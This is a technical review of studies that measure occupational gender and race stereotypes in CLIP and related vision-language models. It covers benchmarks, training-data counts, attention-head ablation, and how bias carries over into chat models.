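FACET tests whether a model can name the job of a visible person. *VisoGender*, a benchmark from Oxford (Hall, Gonçalves Abrantes and colleagues, 2023), instead names the job and has the model choose the pronoun. It contains 690 photographs covering 23 jobs, with equal numbers of men and women in each. For a photograph of a doctor alone, the model chooses between "the doctor and his stethoscope" and "the doctor and her stethoscope", which differ only in the pronoun.

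CLIP's ViT-B/32 chose the correct pronoun for 92% of the people pictured alone, including about 85% of the men and 99% of the women. Women had some of their largest advantages among engineers, architects and accountants. If the job stereotype had outweighed the visible person, the model would often have chosen "his" for women engineers. The gaps between men and women also showed no relationship to each job's share of men in the US workforce. BLIP-2, a model that writes captions, did follow the workforce pattern, and was more accurate for men than for women in jobs that employ few women.

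The gallery has equal numbers of men and women in each job, so a surplus of men cannot explain the results. To keep that balance, the team dropped jobs when they could not find enough pictures of some pairings, such as a woman plumber with a male client, so some of the occupations with the most lopsided gender ratios are missing. Each job has only five single-person photographs per gender, so one mistake changes a group's accuracy by 20 points, and the results for individual jobs are rough.

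### A woman surgeon beside a male nurse

Suppose a photograph shows a woman operating while a male nurse passes her an instrument. Asking a model to choose between "a photo of a surgeon" and "a photo of a nurse" doesn't test for a stereotype, because both captions are true. Asking it to choose between "the surgeon and her nurse", which is correct, and "the surgeon and his nurse" is also inconclusive, because the model could choose the wrong caption just by matching "his" to the man in the picture.

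A fairer choice is between "a woman surgeon and a male nurse" and "a male surgeon and a woman nurse". Each caption mentions a man, a woman and both jobs, so the model has to work out who is doing what. Even then, one wrong answer could be a lucky guess gone bad. The test needs a second photograph with the roles reversed:

| Woman operating, male nurse | Man operating, woman nurse | Likely explanation |
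|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | The model matches each person to the right job |
| Wrong | Correct | It prefers the "male surgeon" caption whatever the picture shows |
| Correct | Wrong | It prefers the "woman surgeon" caption whatever the picture shows |
| Wrong | Wrong | It attaches the jobs to the wrong people |

VisoGender includes 230 photographs of a worker with a client, patient or colleague of the other gender, although it uses the weaker pronoun test. CLIP chose the correct pronoun for only 36% of them, or about 83, which is more than four standard deviations below the 115 or so expected from guessing. It was right for about 54% of the women workers and 19% of the men.

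These errors do not look like a job stereotype, since CLIP mostly gave male workers "her" when they stood beside a woman. Perhaps CLIP's text encoder barely registers grammar, so it encodes "the doctor and her patient" much like "a doctor and a female patient". A separate bias towards "her" would explain the difference between men and women.

#### Who is doing the repair?

In *GABInsight*, Abdollahi, Ghaznavi and colleagues (2024) ran a version of the reversed-roles test on activities such as repairing. They generated about 5,500 pictures with DALL-E 3 because real photographs of the less expected combinations are scarce. The pictures show a man or a woman doing the activity, either alone or with someone of the other gender present. The models had to choose between a caption such as "a woman is repairing and a man is in the scene" and the same caption with the genders swapped.

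Average accuracy across 12 models fell sharply when a second person appeared. It was around 80% when someone of the unexpected gender did the activity alone, but adding a bystander of the expected gender lowered it by about 33 points, to just under 50%. When the person of the expected gender did the activity and the other person was the bystander, accuracy was just over 60%. The team uses the 13.2-point difference between these two mixed-gender scenes as its measure of the stereotype.

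Averaging accuracy over the expected and unexpected scenes roughly separates skill from stereotype. A model that always followed the stereotype would score 100% on the expected scenes and 0% on the unexpected ones, for an average of 50%, the same as guessing. The models' average was between 53% and 57%, so they were barely better than chance at identifying the person acting. The stereotype raised their accuracy by about 6.6 points on the expected scenes and lowered it by about as much on the unexpected ones.

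A model can score high on single-person pictures just by recognising a man or a woman, because both captions name the same activity. When Abdollahi and colleagues had models pick the activity from a list, CLIP's ViT-B/32 ranked the right one first for only 13% of the single-person pictures and 11% of the mixed ones. ViT-L/14 managed 47% and 40%. A model that can't recognise an activity such as repairing is unlikely to identify which person in a mixed picture is doing it.

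When the task was reversed and models had to match a caption to one of two pictures, most scored near 50%, no better than chance. These models therefore showed no stereotype in image search, but they also could not reliably pick the right picture.

The team chose activities that a language model, RoBERTa, strongly associated with one gender, so the 13.2 points apply to stereotyped activities rather than to work in general. Few of the pictures match a job title. For example, a person repairing a device may be a mechanic or someone fixing a toaster at home. The generator may also have rendered the expected and unexpected scenes differently, although the team checked that the two sets were similar in quality and variety.

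### Searches that do not mention gender

Image search raises a different problem because no ranking is correct. If every picture in the collection shows a doctor, "the doctor and their patient" gives no reason to put men first. Wang, Liu and Wang (2021), in *Are Gender-Neutral Queries Really Gender-Neutral?*, proposed a simple measure for such searches:

$$\mathrm{Bias@}K=\frac{\text{number of men}-\text{number of women}}{K}$$

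Here $K$ is the number of pictures returned. The score is 1 if all of them show men, 0 if they show equal numbers of men and women, and −1 if all show women. Abdollahi and colleagues cite the paper as evidence that CLIP gives biased results for gender-neutral queries.

VisoGender applied the measure to its two-person photographs, searching each job's pictures separately. CLIP's top ten results averaged 0.16, or 5.8 men and 4.2 women, and men outnumbered women in 15 of the 23 jobs. Two OpenCLIP models averaged 0.08 and 0.11.

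This modest preference for men may have nothing to do with particular jobs. Each search covers 20 pictures, ten with a male worker and ten with a female one. If the order were random, the standard deviation of the scores across jobs would be 0.23. For CLIP it was 0.22. The model may treat some jobs as more male than others, but these data show only a preference across the whole list.

CLIP's results for "their" suggest the same thing. When the team added it as a third option beside "his" and "her", CLIP chose it for about 13% of men pictured alone and 1% of women. CLIP seems to match neutral wording more closely to pictures of men, which would also rank men higher for a neutral query. Men would then be the default workers, much as Google's SigLIP models scored "male" higher for pictures of objects.

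Every picture in this search shows the right job, so the search cannot reproduce the most striking face-only result, in which "nurse" returned almost no men. A user searching a mixed collection would get both effects, because the model first has to find the nurses and may miss the men among them. Lian and colleagues used neutral prompts to search Flickr30K, a set of captioned everyday photographs. On average, the leading gender's share of the top 1,000 results was about 23% higher than its share of the collection.

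### One scene with twelve different people

Real photographs never differ only in the person's race or gender. Howard, Madasu and colleagues (2023), in *SocialCounterfactuals*, used the image generator Stable Diffusion to make pictures that come closer to this. They wrote 12 versions of a caption such as "a photo of a doctor", one for each combination of six races and two genders, and generated the 12 pictures together. A technique called Prompt-to-Prompt kept the pose, clothes and background much the same by reusing parts of the generator's internal attention pattern.

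The team generated 100 candidates for each set and discarded the poor ones. That left 7,936 race-and-gender sets, or 95,232 pictures, for up to 260 occupations. Further sets varied body type or other physical characteristics, bringing the total to about 171,000 pictures. In a hand-checked sample of the race-and-gender pictures, 97.5% matched their captions.

For each occupation, the researchers searched its pictures with a neutral phrase such as "a construction worker", kept the top 12, and scored them with MaxSkew. All six models showed substantial skew, and CLIP was one of the two with the least. FLAVA and LaCLIP, two other image-text models, had their largest race-and-gender skew for "makeup artist". The gender skew also changed with the race of the people pictured.

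Chance inflates these scores considerably. With 12 places and 12 groups, each group's fair share is one place, so MaxSkew is the logarithm of the number of places the leading group gets. A random ranking would give some group at least three places about 69% of the time, for a score of 1.10 or more. A model's median skew therefore means little unless it is compared with that of shuffled rankings.

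A score of zero is much more informative, because it requires exactly one picture from each group. For an occupation with 30 sets, a random ranking would produce one about once in 15,000 tries, but CLIP scored zero for several occupations. It probably returned all 12 versions of one scene, which would mean that the setting and clothes affected its ranking more than race and gender did. A shortage of pictures probably doesn't explain the zeros, since another model, SLIP, never scored zero.

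The design has its own weakness, because the team used CLIP to filter the pictures. They removed pictures that CLIP matched poorly to their captions, along with sets in which it did not detect the intended race or gender often enough. If CLIP had trouble recognising a Black woman as an engineer, this filter may have removed some of the pictures that would have revealed the problem. That could make CLIP look less biased than it is, and it makes the comparison with the other five models unfair.

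Howard and colleagues show that race and gender affect the ranking when the scene is nearly constant, but MaxSkew cannot show whether white men rank highest for executives or Indian men rank highest for surgeons.

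## Where do the links come from?

The gender links come mostly from the training data, where the word "nurse" usually appears with pictures of women and "CEO" with pictures of men. Counts of these pairings predict most of the variation in how strongly a model links different words to men or women. Nobody has shown the same for race, and researchers disagree about whether larger datasets or larger encoders strengthen stereotypes.

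### Pronouns beside job titles

Hamidieh and colleagues looked for the source of OpenCLIP's job stereotypes in LAION-400M, a version of LAION with about 400 million image-text pairs. They took seven job words for which they had found a gender stereotype and collected the captions that contained both the word and a gendered pronoun:

| Job word | Female | Male | Captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maid | 72.1% | 27.9% | 6,917 |
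| Nurse | 69.0% | 31.0% | 18,742 |
| Housekeeper | 65.7% | 34.3% | 787 |
| Assistant | 43.6% | 56.4% | 12,423 |
| Farmer | 32.6% | 67.4% | 11,493 |
| Porter | 32.1% | 67.9% | 2,784 |
| CEO | 25.8% | 74.2% | 11,939 |

These figures are rough. In "the nurse took his temperature", the pronoun probably refers to the patient, not the nurse. Captions without a pronoun aren't counted, which may leave out most stock photographs of nurses. The team also started from words with a known stereotype, so the table can't show how well captions predict a model's links in general.

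### How the loss turns counts into distances

CLIP's training moves each caption towards its own picture and away from the others in the batch. The loss has no term for gender, but if about seven in ten pictures captioned "nurse" show a woman, training moves the phrase towards whatever features pictures of women share. The pictures it moves away from are a cross-section of the whole dataset.

These two forces balance when the model's shares match the frequencies in the data. With very large batches and encoders flexible enough to fit the data perfectly, the balance point is

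$$t\,x\cdot y=\log\frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}+c$$

Here $p(x,y)$ is how often picture $x$ and caption $y$ occur together, $p(x)$ and $p(y)$ are how often each occurs overall, and $c$ is a constant. The fraction is 1 if the picture and caption occur together only as often as they would by chance.

If a dataset has equal numbers of men and women, and 69% of its "nurse" captions belong to pictures of women, a picture of a woman is 0.69/0.31, or 2.2, times as likely to have a "nurse" caption as a picture that differs only in showing a man. The natural logarithm of 2.2 is 0.80. OpenAI capped the scaling factor $t$ at 100, and at that value the two pictures' cosine similarities with the caption differ by 0.80/100, or 0.008. A gap this small can still change the order of search results if it is consistent.

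Real encoders only approximate this balance, and the formula doesn't determine how they extend it to pictures unlike those in training, such as a cropped face with no uniform.

### From 69% to 96%

In the healthcare test by Siddiqui and colleagues, women made up about 96% of the top 100 faces for "nurse". Much of the 27-point difference between this result and the captions could come from looking only at the top 100, so it doesn't show that the models exaggerated the captions' imbalance by that much.

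Take the earlier bell-curve example of a gallery with equal numbers of women and men, and suppose the women's average similarity to "nurse" is one standard deviation higher. The share of women then depends on how many faces the researcher counts:

| Faces counted | Women |
|---|---|
| Top half | 69% |
| Top tenth | 87% |
| Top hundredth | 95% |
| Top 100 | 97% |

Every row describes the same model. The first row matches the caption count only because of the gap chosen for the example. With any gap of this kind, though, the share of women rises as the cut-off gets stricter.

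Other causes may contribute. The pronoun count may understate how many of LAION's nurses are women, and two of the four models in the healthcare test were trained on OpenAI's unpublished data rather than LAION. Training could also amplify the imbalance. A fairer comparison would compare counts of the people in the pictures with an average over a whole gallery.

### Labelling 200 million people

Girrbach and colleagues made that comparison possible by labelling the people in LAION-400M one by one. They used a copy from September 2022 that contained 90.7% of the original pairs, and ran YOLO11, a program that draws a box around each person it detects. It drew about 277 million boxes. An annotator checked 200 pictures and found that 82.5% were correct, 10% had a box around something that wasn't a person, and 7.5% missed somebody. The team then dropped boxes with a side shorter than 30 pixels,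 because gender labels become unreliable at that size. That left 199.9 million boxes in 107.5 million pictures.

To label gender, the researchers had three chat-type models classify a sample of three million boxes as female, male, mixed or unclear. They kept 100,000 boxes on which the models agreed, though for "mixed" two out of three was sometimes enough. They used most of these boxes to train a SigLIP classifier, which then labelled the whole dataset. On boxes held back from training, the classifier matched the agreed label 97.2% of the time.

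Before labelling race, the team also searched the captions for countries and other terms associated with each of seven racial groups, to find enough pictures of the rarer ones. The same three models then labelled a million pictures per group, and the team again kept only those on which all three agreed. The resulting classifier matched 87.4% of these labels.

Using SigLIP as the labeller could bias the counts towards the stereotype they are supposed to explain. If SigLIP links scrubs to women, for example, it may label an unclear figure in scrubs as female.

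#### Who appears

Men account for about 42% of the bounding boxes and women for 35%. Only 17% of the pictures show both men and women, so a caption that names a job usually appears with people of one gender, which makes the link between the job and that gender easy to learn.

The surplus of men affects how to read the pronoun counts, because the formula above compares each pairing with the ratio expected by chance, which here is 1.2 men for every woman. "CEO" has 2.9 male captions for every female one, or 2.4 times the chance ratio. "Nurse" has 2.2 female captions for every male one, or 2.7 times the chance ratio. "Nurse" is therefore more skewed than "CEO", even though its captions are 69% female and those for "CEO" are 74% male. This is consistent with the stronger links to women in the face searches. "Assistant" is almost neutral after the adjustment. The adjustment assumes that pronouns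 in captions have the same baseline as people in pictures, which nobody has checked.

White people account for about 28% of the boxes, roughly four times the share of Black people, the next largest group. More than half the boxes have no clear race label, so white people are the majority in the boxes with a clear label. The true majority may be larger, because the classifier wrongly marked white people as "unclear" more often than people of other races.

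The captions may also help explain why Indian faces rank so high for medical jobs. Among pictures that show a person, 601,939 have captions that name India, almost as many as the United States (603,457) and more than twice as many as the United Kingdom. That would give a model many Indian people to connect with English job titles. But these counts cover all subjects, not just medicine, and American captions may seldom mention the country.

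#### Who appears with what

Girrbach and colleagues did not publish a table of jobs by race, so the nearest evidence is the topics that distinguish each combination of race and gender. They had a chat model describe every person, then grouped the descriptions into topics using sparse autoencoders, which are networks that find recurring patterns in data. They then calculated how much more often each topic occurred with each group than chance would predict.

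"Management" and "business and finance" were among the 20 most distinctive topics for white men, which fits the link between white men and "CEO". The topics for Southeast Asian men included "construction & power tools" and "waste management", while those for Black men were mostly sports. The topics for white women included pregnancy, weddings and beauty pageants. The topics for South Asian men included "judge" but no medical topic.

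These lists should be read with caution because they come from machine-written descriptions that CLIP never saw in training, and some entries make little sense, such as "volcanic eruption" for Black women. A topic can also be common for a group without being distinctive of it, so the lists do not rule out a large number of South Asian doctors.

The result for crime is clearer because the team searched the original captions for 63 crime-related words. Men appeared with these words 57% more often than their share of the dataset would predict, Black people 51% more often and Middle Eastern people 206% more often. White and East Asian people each appeared 22% less often. Captions can thus contain strong racial associations, but these findings don't show that captions also link race to profession.

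#### How much the counts explain

To compare the data with the models, the team used 2,261 words for social roles and occupations, such as "sailor", "client" and "homeowner". For each word, they took the pictures that showed only men or only women and calculated the women's share. They also measured how much closer the word lay to pictures of women than to pictures of men in a CLIP-style model trained on LAION-400M. For this they used an effect size like C-ASC, which avoids the top-100 effect.

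The two measures had a correlation of 0.75 to 0.84, depending on which pictures the team used to test the model. A straight line accounted for 57–71% of the variation ($R^2$), which the team summarises as 60–70% of gender bias. The fit was best on pictures from LAION itself, and 12 CLIP models showed similar trends.

The 60–70% figure describes how well the data predict which words lean further towards women or men than others, not how much of the link between "nurse" and women comes from the captions. If a model doubled every imbalance in its training data, $R^2$ would stay the same, so the figure cannot show whether training amplifies stereotypes.

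A curved line fits slightly better than a straight one, by one to three points. Words with a very strong male lean in the data lean more strongly male in the model than a straight line predicts. Words with equal numbers of men and women in the data also tend to lean male in the model, which is consistent with the general preference for men described earlier.

Some of the remaining variation could come from indirect links. If "ward" often appears near "nurse", it may become associated with women even in captions where no woman appears. Errors in the labels would also weaken the fit. The correlation was low for two narrow sets of words, 59 crime words and 42 personality traits, so the 60–70% may not hold for a short list of professions.

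The results for race were inconclusive because too few of the words appeared with non-white people. It is plausible that the models learned to associate white people with prestigious jobs from the training data, but this remains untested at this scale.

### What differs between models?

Counting pairings in one dataset can't show what would happen if the data changed. *FairDeDup* (2024) describes a more direct test, in which researchers trained CLIP-style models on the full LAION-400M and on a version without near-duplicates. Removing the duplicates strengthened some biases and weakened others. The choice of training pictures can therefore alter a model's biases, though not in a uniform direction. (Rebalancing the data on purpose is a separate question, for the section on removing the links.)

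Other researchers compare existing models. Their three largest comparisons examined associations other than jobs, so they provide only indirect evidence about occupational stereotypes.

#### More data and more human judgements

In *Dataset Scale and Societal Consistency Mediate Facial Impression Bias in Vision-Language AI*, Wolfe, Dangol and colleagues (2024) tested whether 43 CLIP models associate faces with the same traits as people do. They used 1,004 computer-generated faces, each rated by at least 30 people on 34 attributes, from "happy" to "trustworthy". For each attribute, they compared each face's similarity to two opposite phrases, then correlated the results with the human ratings.

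To separate the possible causes, one study focused on 27 models that combined three encoder designs, three dataset sizes and three lengths of training. The best predictor of a match with human ratings was how much people agreed with one another about the attribute. Dataset size also had a significant effect, while encoder size and length of training did not.

Most of the gain in correlation came between 80 million and 400 million image-text pairs, when 17 of the 34 attributes showed a large increase. A few subtler attributes rose later. The correlation for "trustworthy" was −0.06 at 80 million pairs, 0.04 at 400 million and 0.36 at two billion, while "smart" rose from 0.25 to 0.45 and then levelled off. Trustworthiness is not visible in a face, so a higher correlation for it suggests a learned prejudice. For "happy" or "long-haired", a higher correlation may only mean that the model recognizes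 these attributes more accurately.

By analogy, a job stereotype that most people share should be easier for a model to learn than one that people dispute. That might be one reason "nurse" gives more consistent results than "dermatologist".

#### The choice of dataset

In *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance*, Kshitish Ghate and colleagues compared 131 models trained on 26 datasets. They measured whether a model places one race, gender or age group closer than another to pleasant words and pictures. They also included comparisons that don't involve people, such as flowers and insects. Across 3,406 results, the family of training data predicted the size of the association, but encoder design, encoder size and dataset size did not.

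The baseline was models trained on CC12M, a set of 12 million image-text pairs whose makers had replaced names with the word "person". Compared with these, models trained on LAION had effect sizes 0.33 higher on average, and those trained on OpenAI's data 0.35 higher. The largest difference, 0.61, was for models trained on a dataset that a neural network had filtered for quality.

Replacing names may explain CC12M's low score. Girrbach and colleagues ran their classifiers on CC12M and found much the same mix of people as in LAION, with somewhat more white people, so who is pictured probably doesn't explain the difference. But CC12M is also much smaller than most of the other datasets, and a statistical adjustment for size can't fully separate the effect of size from that of replacing names.

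The increase for filtered data is harder to interpret. The regression pooled the tests on people with those on flowers and insects, where a stronger association with pleasantness usually went with better general performance. Filtering might therefore raise the pooled score partly because it produces a better model. The ranking of datasets also does not hold for jobs. DataComp, another web collection, scored about the same as OpenAI's data in this analysis, but in *Pruning the Paradox* a DataComp model had half the gender skew of OpenAI's model for job titles.

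#### Data against encoder size

Al Sahili, Patras and Purver (2025), in *Data Matters Most*, compared six models to find out which matters more. They measured how unevenly the models assigned crime labels and unflattering descriptions of warmth or assertiveness to different groups. They used faces from FairFace and pictures with more background from a collection called PATA. Averaging their three tests gives these scores, where 0 means equal treatment:

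| Model and training pairs | Gender, FairFace | Gender, PATA | Race, FairFace | Race, PATA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32, 400 million | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.87 | 1.31 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, 400 million | 0.19 | 0.14 | 1.90 | 0.68 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/32, 400 million | 0.32 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.33 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/32, 2 billion | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.61 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-L/14, 400 million | 1.12 | 1.14 | 1.10 | 0.87 |
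| OpenCLIP ViT-L/14, 2 billion | 1.21 | 0.57 | 1.53 | 1.66 |

The paper's abstract says that LAION reduces gender skew and increases racial skew, but its results section reports more gender skew with LAION. In the scores at 400 million pairs, gender skew is higher with LAION in three of four comparisons, and racial skew is lower in three of four. This agrees with Hamidieh and colleagues, who found that OpenCLIP had the most gender skew and the least racial skew.

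When the training data grows from 400 million to two billion image-text pairs, gender skew rises on FairFace but falls on PATA, and racial skew rises in three comparisons out of four. These scores don't support Al Sahili and colleagues' further conclusion that the larger dataset makes everything worse.

The title's claim is also too strong. A larger encoder reduces gender skew in OpenAI's models but increases it in three of four OpenCLIP comparisons, by as much as 0.80 on FairFace. The effect of the data depends on the encoder, since replacing OpenAI's data with LAION changes the score by a similar amount for the large encoder but by much less for the small one. The crime test also dominates these averages, because crime labels are rare and the score uses ratios, so a few faces can change the score a lot.

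#### Where the comparisons disagree

| | More training pairs | Larger encoder | Different data source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wolfe and colleagues | Closer to human judgements | No detectable effect | Not tested separately |
| Ghate and colleagues | No detectable effect | No detectable effect | Strong effect |
| Al Sahili and colleagues | Mixed | Opposite effects in the two families | Depends on encoder and group |

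Berg and colleagues add dataset size as a fourth answer. Across nine models, larger datasets tended to go with less gender bias. Ghate and colleagues point out that their own result contradicts this.

Some of these conflicts are smaller than they appear. If a larger encoder reduces skew in one family and increases it in another, an average over many families will show no effect. According to Girrbach and colleagues' summary, a 2024 audit of 14 models by Birhane and colleagues found a similar pattern. Moving from 400 million to two billion LAION image-text pairs raised the probability of labelling Black and Latino men "criminal" by more than 60% for some large encoders and lowered it for some small ones. An earlier paper, *On Hate Scaling Laws For Data-Swamps* (2023), explains that LAION suits this kind of test because OpenCLIP offers versions of the same architecture trained on each amount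 of data.

Language may also influence the links. *Breaking Language Barriers or Reinforcing Bias?* (2025) reports the strongest gender and racial skew in Hindi and Xhosa, which have the fewest captions, and amplified stereotypes in Spanish and French, whose grammar marks gender. Grammar could especially affect job titles, since French has separate words for a male and a female nurse, but the skew scores do not separate the effect of grammar from other differences between the languages.

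### Inside the image encoder

Another approach is to look for the parts of a trained model that carry the link. Alaa Yasser and colleagues did this in *Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder*, the 2026 study in which a model labelled most female doctors "nurse". Besides the gender differences in 19 of the 42 job classes, the model's labels differed significantly by age in seven.

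CLIP's ViT-L/14 image encoder has 24 layers with 16 attention heads each, or 384 heads. Each head collects information from different patches of the picture and adds the result to a running total, which becomes the image embedding. Because the contributions are added together, researchers can examine each one separately and compare it with text.

#### How the team chose and removed heads

For each job, the team averaged a head's contribution across all photographs of that job. They compared this average with phrases for the job, such as "physician", and for each demographic group, such as "woman" or "masculine face". They treated a head as suspect if its average output matched one group clearly better than the others and was also somewhat related to the job.

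Both conditions needed a threshold, so the team tried 2,400 combinations of thresholds and kept the one that most reduced the gender differences without lowering accuracy. That combination selected four heads, all in the last three layers. As a separate check, the team searched about 3,500 phrases for those that best described what made a head's output vary. The phrases for one head in the final layer included "a photo of a woman".

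The team removed a head by replacing its output for each photograph with its average output over all photographs. The head then added the same value to the total for every photograph, so it no longer helped distinguish between them.

#### What changed for gender

The overall effect was small. The team measured the gender differences with Cramér's V, which is 0 when the labels don't depend on gender and 1 when the dependence is as strong as possible. Cramér's V fell from 0.381 to 0.362, a drop of 5%, while accuracy rose from 64.3% to 64.7%. In ten trials that each removed four random heads from the same layers, V averaged 0.381.

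The change was much larger for doctors:

| Heads removed | Female doctors labelled "doctor" | Female doctors labelled "nurse" | Male doctors labelled "doctor" | Male doctors labelled "nurse" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.4% | 78.2% | 37.2% | 39.4% |
| One head in the final layer | 26.3% | 60.9% | 38.3% | 37.8% |
| All four | 29.6% | 55.3% | 38.3% | 36.7% |

The one head accounts for most of the improvement. It had a similar effect on female craftspeople, whom the model often labelled "seller". But accuracy for nurses fell by 5.4 points, because the model now labelled more of them "doctor". Of the 19 classes with a gender difference, accuracy rose in 11 and fell in seven.

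Choosing the thresholds on the same photographs that produced the final scores could have exaggerated the result. Comparison with the random sets does not fully rule this out, because each random set was a single draw and the chosen set was the best of many. However, the drop of 0.019 is more than nine times the standard deviation of the random sets. The best of 2,400 random draws would typically be only about three and a half standard deviations from the average, so luck is unlikely to explain the drop.

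The result shows a route by which gender affects the job label, but not where the stereotype originates. A head that responds to women is only detecting gender. The error arises when the model compares that signal with a text embedding for "nurse" that is itself skewed toward women. Removing heads from the image encoder doesn't change the text embedding.

#### What changed for age

The same method found three suspect heads for age, including the final-layer head that had mattered most for gender. Removing all three lowered Cramér's V for age only from 0.224 to 0.222. Removing random heads instead gave 0.226 (standard deviation 0.001), so here the search over thresholds might account for the whole difference.

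The age gap was largest for guards, where the model correctly labelled 89.3% of the young ones and 44.8% of the older ones. After the removal, it still labelled 44.8% of older guards correctly, and the overall age difference for guards had grown slightly. With only 29 older guards in the set, a small improvement would be hard to detect. The team suggests that age information may be spread over many heads. It is also possible that phrases such as "senior" and "elder" describe the visible signs of age too poorly to identify the right heads.

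## Do the links carry over into systems built on CLIP?

CLIP's job links carry over directly into image search, which ranks pictures by their similarity to a phrase. Chat models and image generators keep only part of CLIP and add large networks of their own, so its influence is harder to trace. These systems also stereotype jobs by gender, but they often default to a man even for jobs that CLIP links to women.

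### Which parts of CLIP each system keeps

A job link in CLIP involves both encoders, but most systems built on CLIP use only one of them:

| System | Image encoder | Text encoder | Main addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image search | Kept | Kept | A ranking by similarity |
| Chat model or captioner | Kept | Dropped | A language model |
| Image generator | Usually dropped | Kept | A network that draws the picture |

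In a typical chat model, the image encoder turns each patch of a photograph into a vector. A small network called a connector converts these vectors into the form the language model uses for words, and the language model writes the answer. CLIP's text embedding for "nurse" is not used, but the language model has its own associations with the word.

In a generator such as Stable Diffusion, the text encoder turns the prompt into vectors that guide a second network as it produces the picture. Mandal and colleagues found a link between jobs and gender in CLIP's text encoder alone, so the link could reach the picture through these vectors. But the second network is also trained on captioned pictures, and it could pick up the same stereotype from them.

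### Does more bias in CLIP mean more bias later?

Two studies from 2025 seem to give opposite answers. In *Biases Propagate in Encoder-based Vision-Language Models*, Ghate, Charlesworth and colleagues (2025) found that bias in the embeddings closely tracks bias in search results. They studied how groups are linked to pleasant or unpleasant content, not to jobs. Kshitish Ghate also led the comparison of 131 models described earlier.

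In one experiment they used 1,000 face images for each of six groups: Asian, Black and white men and women. They measured how much closer each image was to the 25 most pleasant words than to the 25 most unpleasant. The score works like Wolfe and Caliskan's for "we" and "they", but is divided by the spread. They then retrieved the 500 words, out of about 20,000, that best matched the image, and averaged human ratings of how pleasant those words were. They used Spearman's ρ, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, to measure how well the two scores agreed. They also searched from text to images and tested two sizes of CLIP and BLIP-2. The average of 114 such correlations was 0.83.

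This result is partly to be expected, because both scores are calculated from the same cosine similarities. An image close to the most pleasant words is usually close to other pleasant words too. Also, 42 of the 114 correlations are baseline checks, such as whether pleasant pictures retrieve pleasant words. The team argues that the agreement is not automatic, because it varied between groups. In one text-to-image test with BLIP-2, ρ was 0.86 for white women and 0.51 for Asian men.

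The face searches described earlier already show how CLIP's embeddings affect search results for job titles. A user would see the same skew in a search engine that used only CLIP. A commercial engine may also use captions, clicks or filters, which could increase or reduce the skew.

#### Ten encoders and one language model

Ramos, Hirota and colleagues (2025), in *From Global to Local*, tested whether bias carries over when CLIP becomes part of a chat model. They chose ten OpenCLIP models with similar accuracy but different levels of bias, and connected each to the same language model, Phi-3. They froze both models and trained only the connector, using the same data each time.

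Before this training, they measured how unevenly each CLIP model retrieved captions for different groups and how skewed its face searches were. Afterwards, they measured bias in question answering and captioning. Some of these later measures compared accuracy between groups, and others tested how strongly the wording depended on the pictured person's gender or skin tone.

None of the 28 correlations between earlier and later bias was statistically significant. The strongest, 0.61 (p = 0.06), was between ethnicity bias in CLIP and skin-tone bias in the finished model.

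With only ten models, a correlation must reach about 0.65 to be statistically significant. By a rough calculation, each test would detect a true correlation of 0.8 about four times in five, but a correlation of 0.5 less than a third of the time. The study is therefore good evidence against a very strong relationship but weak evidence against a moderate one.

Ramos and colleagues suggest that the models become alike because every connector has to match the same frozen language model. As evidence, they report that the average similarity between the models' embedding spaces rose from 0.940 to 0.994. To measure this, they listed the cosine similarities between all pairs of pictures for each model, then compared the lists, again by cosine similarity. Two lists of positive numbers that vary little will score close to 1 even if the models disagree about which pictures are most alike, so the rise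 may partly mean that the connectors place all pictures closer together.

#### Why the results don't conflict

Both results can be true because Ghate and colleagues compare images or phrases within one model whose embeddings stay the same, while Ramos and colleagues compare different models after adding a connector and a language model.

A comparison across models can also miss a stereotype that all of them share. If all ten encoders linked nurses' clothing to women equally strongly, and all ten chat models then called a masked nurse "she", the stereotype would have carried over in every case, but the correlation would not show it because the models don't differ. Chat models could therefore still stereotype nurses, despite the finding that CLIP's bias does not predict later bias.

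A model's measured bias also depends on the test pictures. Ramos and colleagues ranked 29 CLIP models by gender bias on a set of web photographs and again on groups of similar pictures within it. The overall ranking had a correlation of 0.59 with the ranking for watermarked photographs, but −0.01 with the ranking for sports pictures and −0.12 with the ranking for pictures with guitars. A single bias score may therefore be a poor guide to how a model treats a particular kind of picture.

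### What chat models answer and what they encode

Marin-Llobet and colleagues tested job stereotypes in chat models more directly. They had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash create 60 pictures for each of 15 jobs, with the worker's face hidden or missing, and a human checker removed any with visible signs of gender. When asked to describe the worker, three of the four models almost always used neutral words such as "person". The exception was LLaVA, which described 80% of delivery drivers as male.

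The team then told the models to guess "male" or "female". These are the percentages of "male" answers for some of the jobs:

| Job | Women in the US workforce | Qwen2-VL | Qwen2.5-VL | LLaVA | InternVL2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firefighter | 5% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Scientist | 49% | 88% | 88% | 98% | 98% |
| Maid or cleaner | 86% | 98% | 98% | 98% | 98% |
| Nurse | 87% | 33% | 35% | 58% | 47% |
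| Hairdresser | 92% | 88% | 88% | 97% | 92% |
| Preschool teacher | 97% | 40% | 47% | 73% | 53% |
| Makeup artist | 98% | 12% | 20% | 40% | 12% |

The job still affects the answer, since nurses and makeup artists are among the workers that the models least often call male. But the models' general tendency to answer "male" outweighs the female stereotype for hairdressers and maids.

The results for LLaVA are the most relevant because its image encoder comes from OpenAI's CLIP. The healthcare face searches returned almost only women for "nurse", but LLaVA called 58% of the ambiguous nurses male. The tests differ, since the search starts from a job title and compares it with visible faces, while the chat test shows the job and hides the face. Still, LLaVA's majority answer was the opposite of what CLIP's stereotype would predict.

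#### Inside the language model

To see what the models encode, the team took the vector for each image patch at each layer of the language model and found the 20 nearest entries in a balanced list of gendered words, such as "father" and "girl". The score for a patch is

$$\frac{n_{\text{female}}-n_{\text{male}}}{20}$$

A patch with 15 female neighbours and five male ones scores 0.5. A picture's score is the average of the 5% of its patches with the strongest scores in either direction.

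For florists, hairdressers and preschool teachers, the scores leaned female in the middle layers, but most of that lean disappeared by the last layer. Male leans persisted through the last layer. Qwen2-VL showed a milder version of this pattern even before instruction tuning, so the tuning did not create it.

The female lean also depended on clothing, and more than doubled when a nurse's scrubs changed from blue to pink. An image encoder could therefore pass on a gender association through uniform colour, even when the person's gender is hidden.

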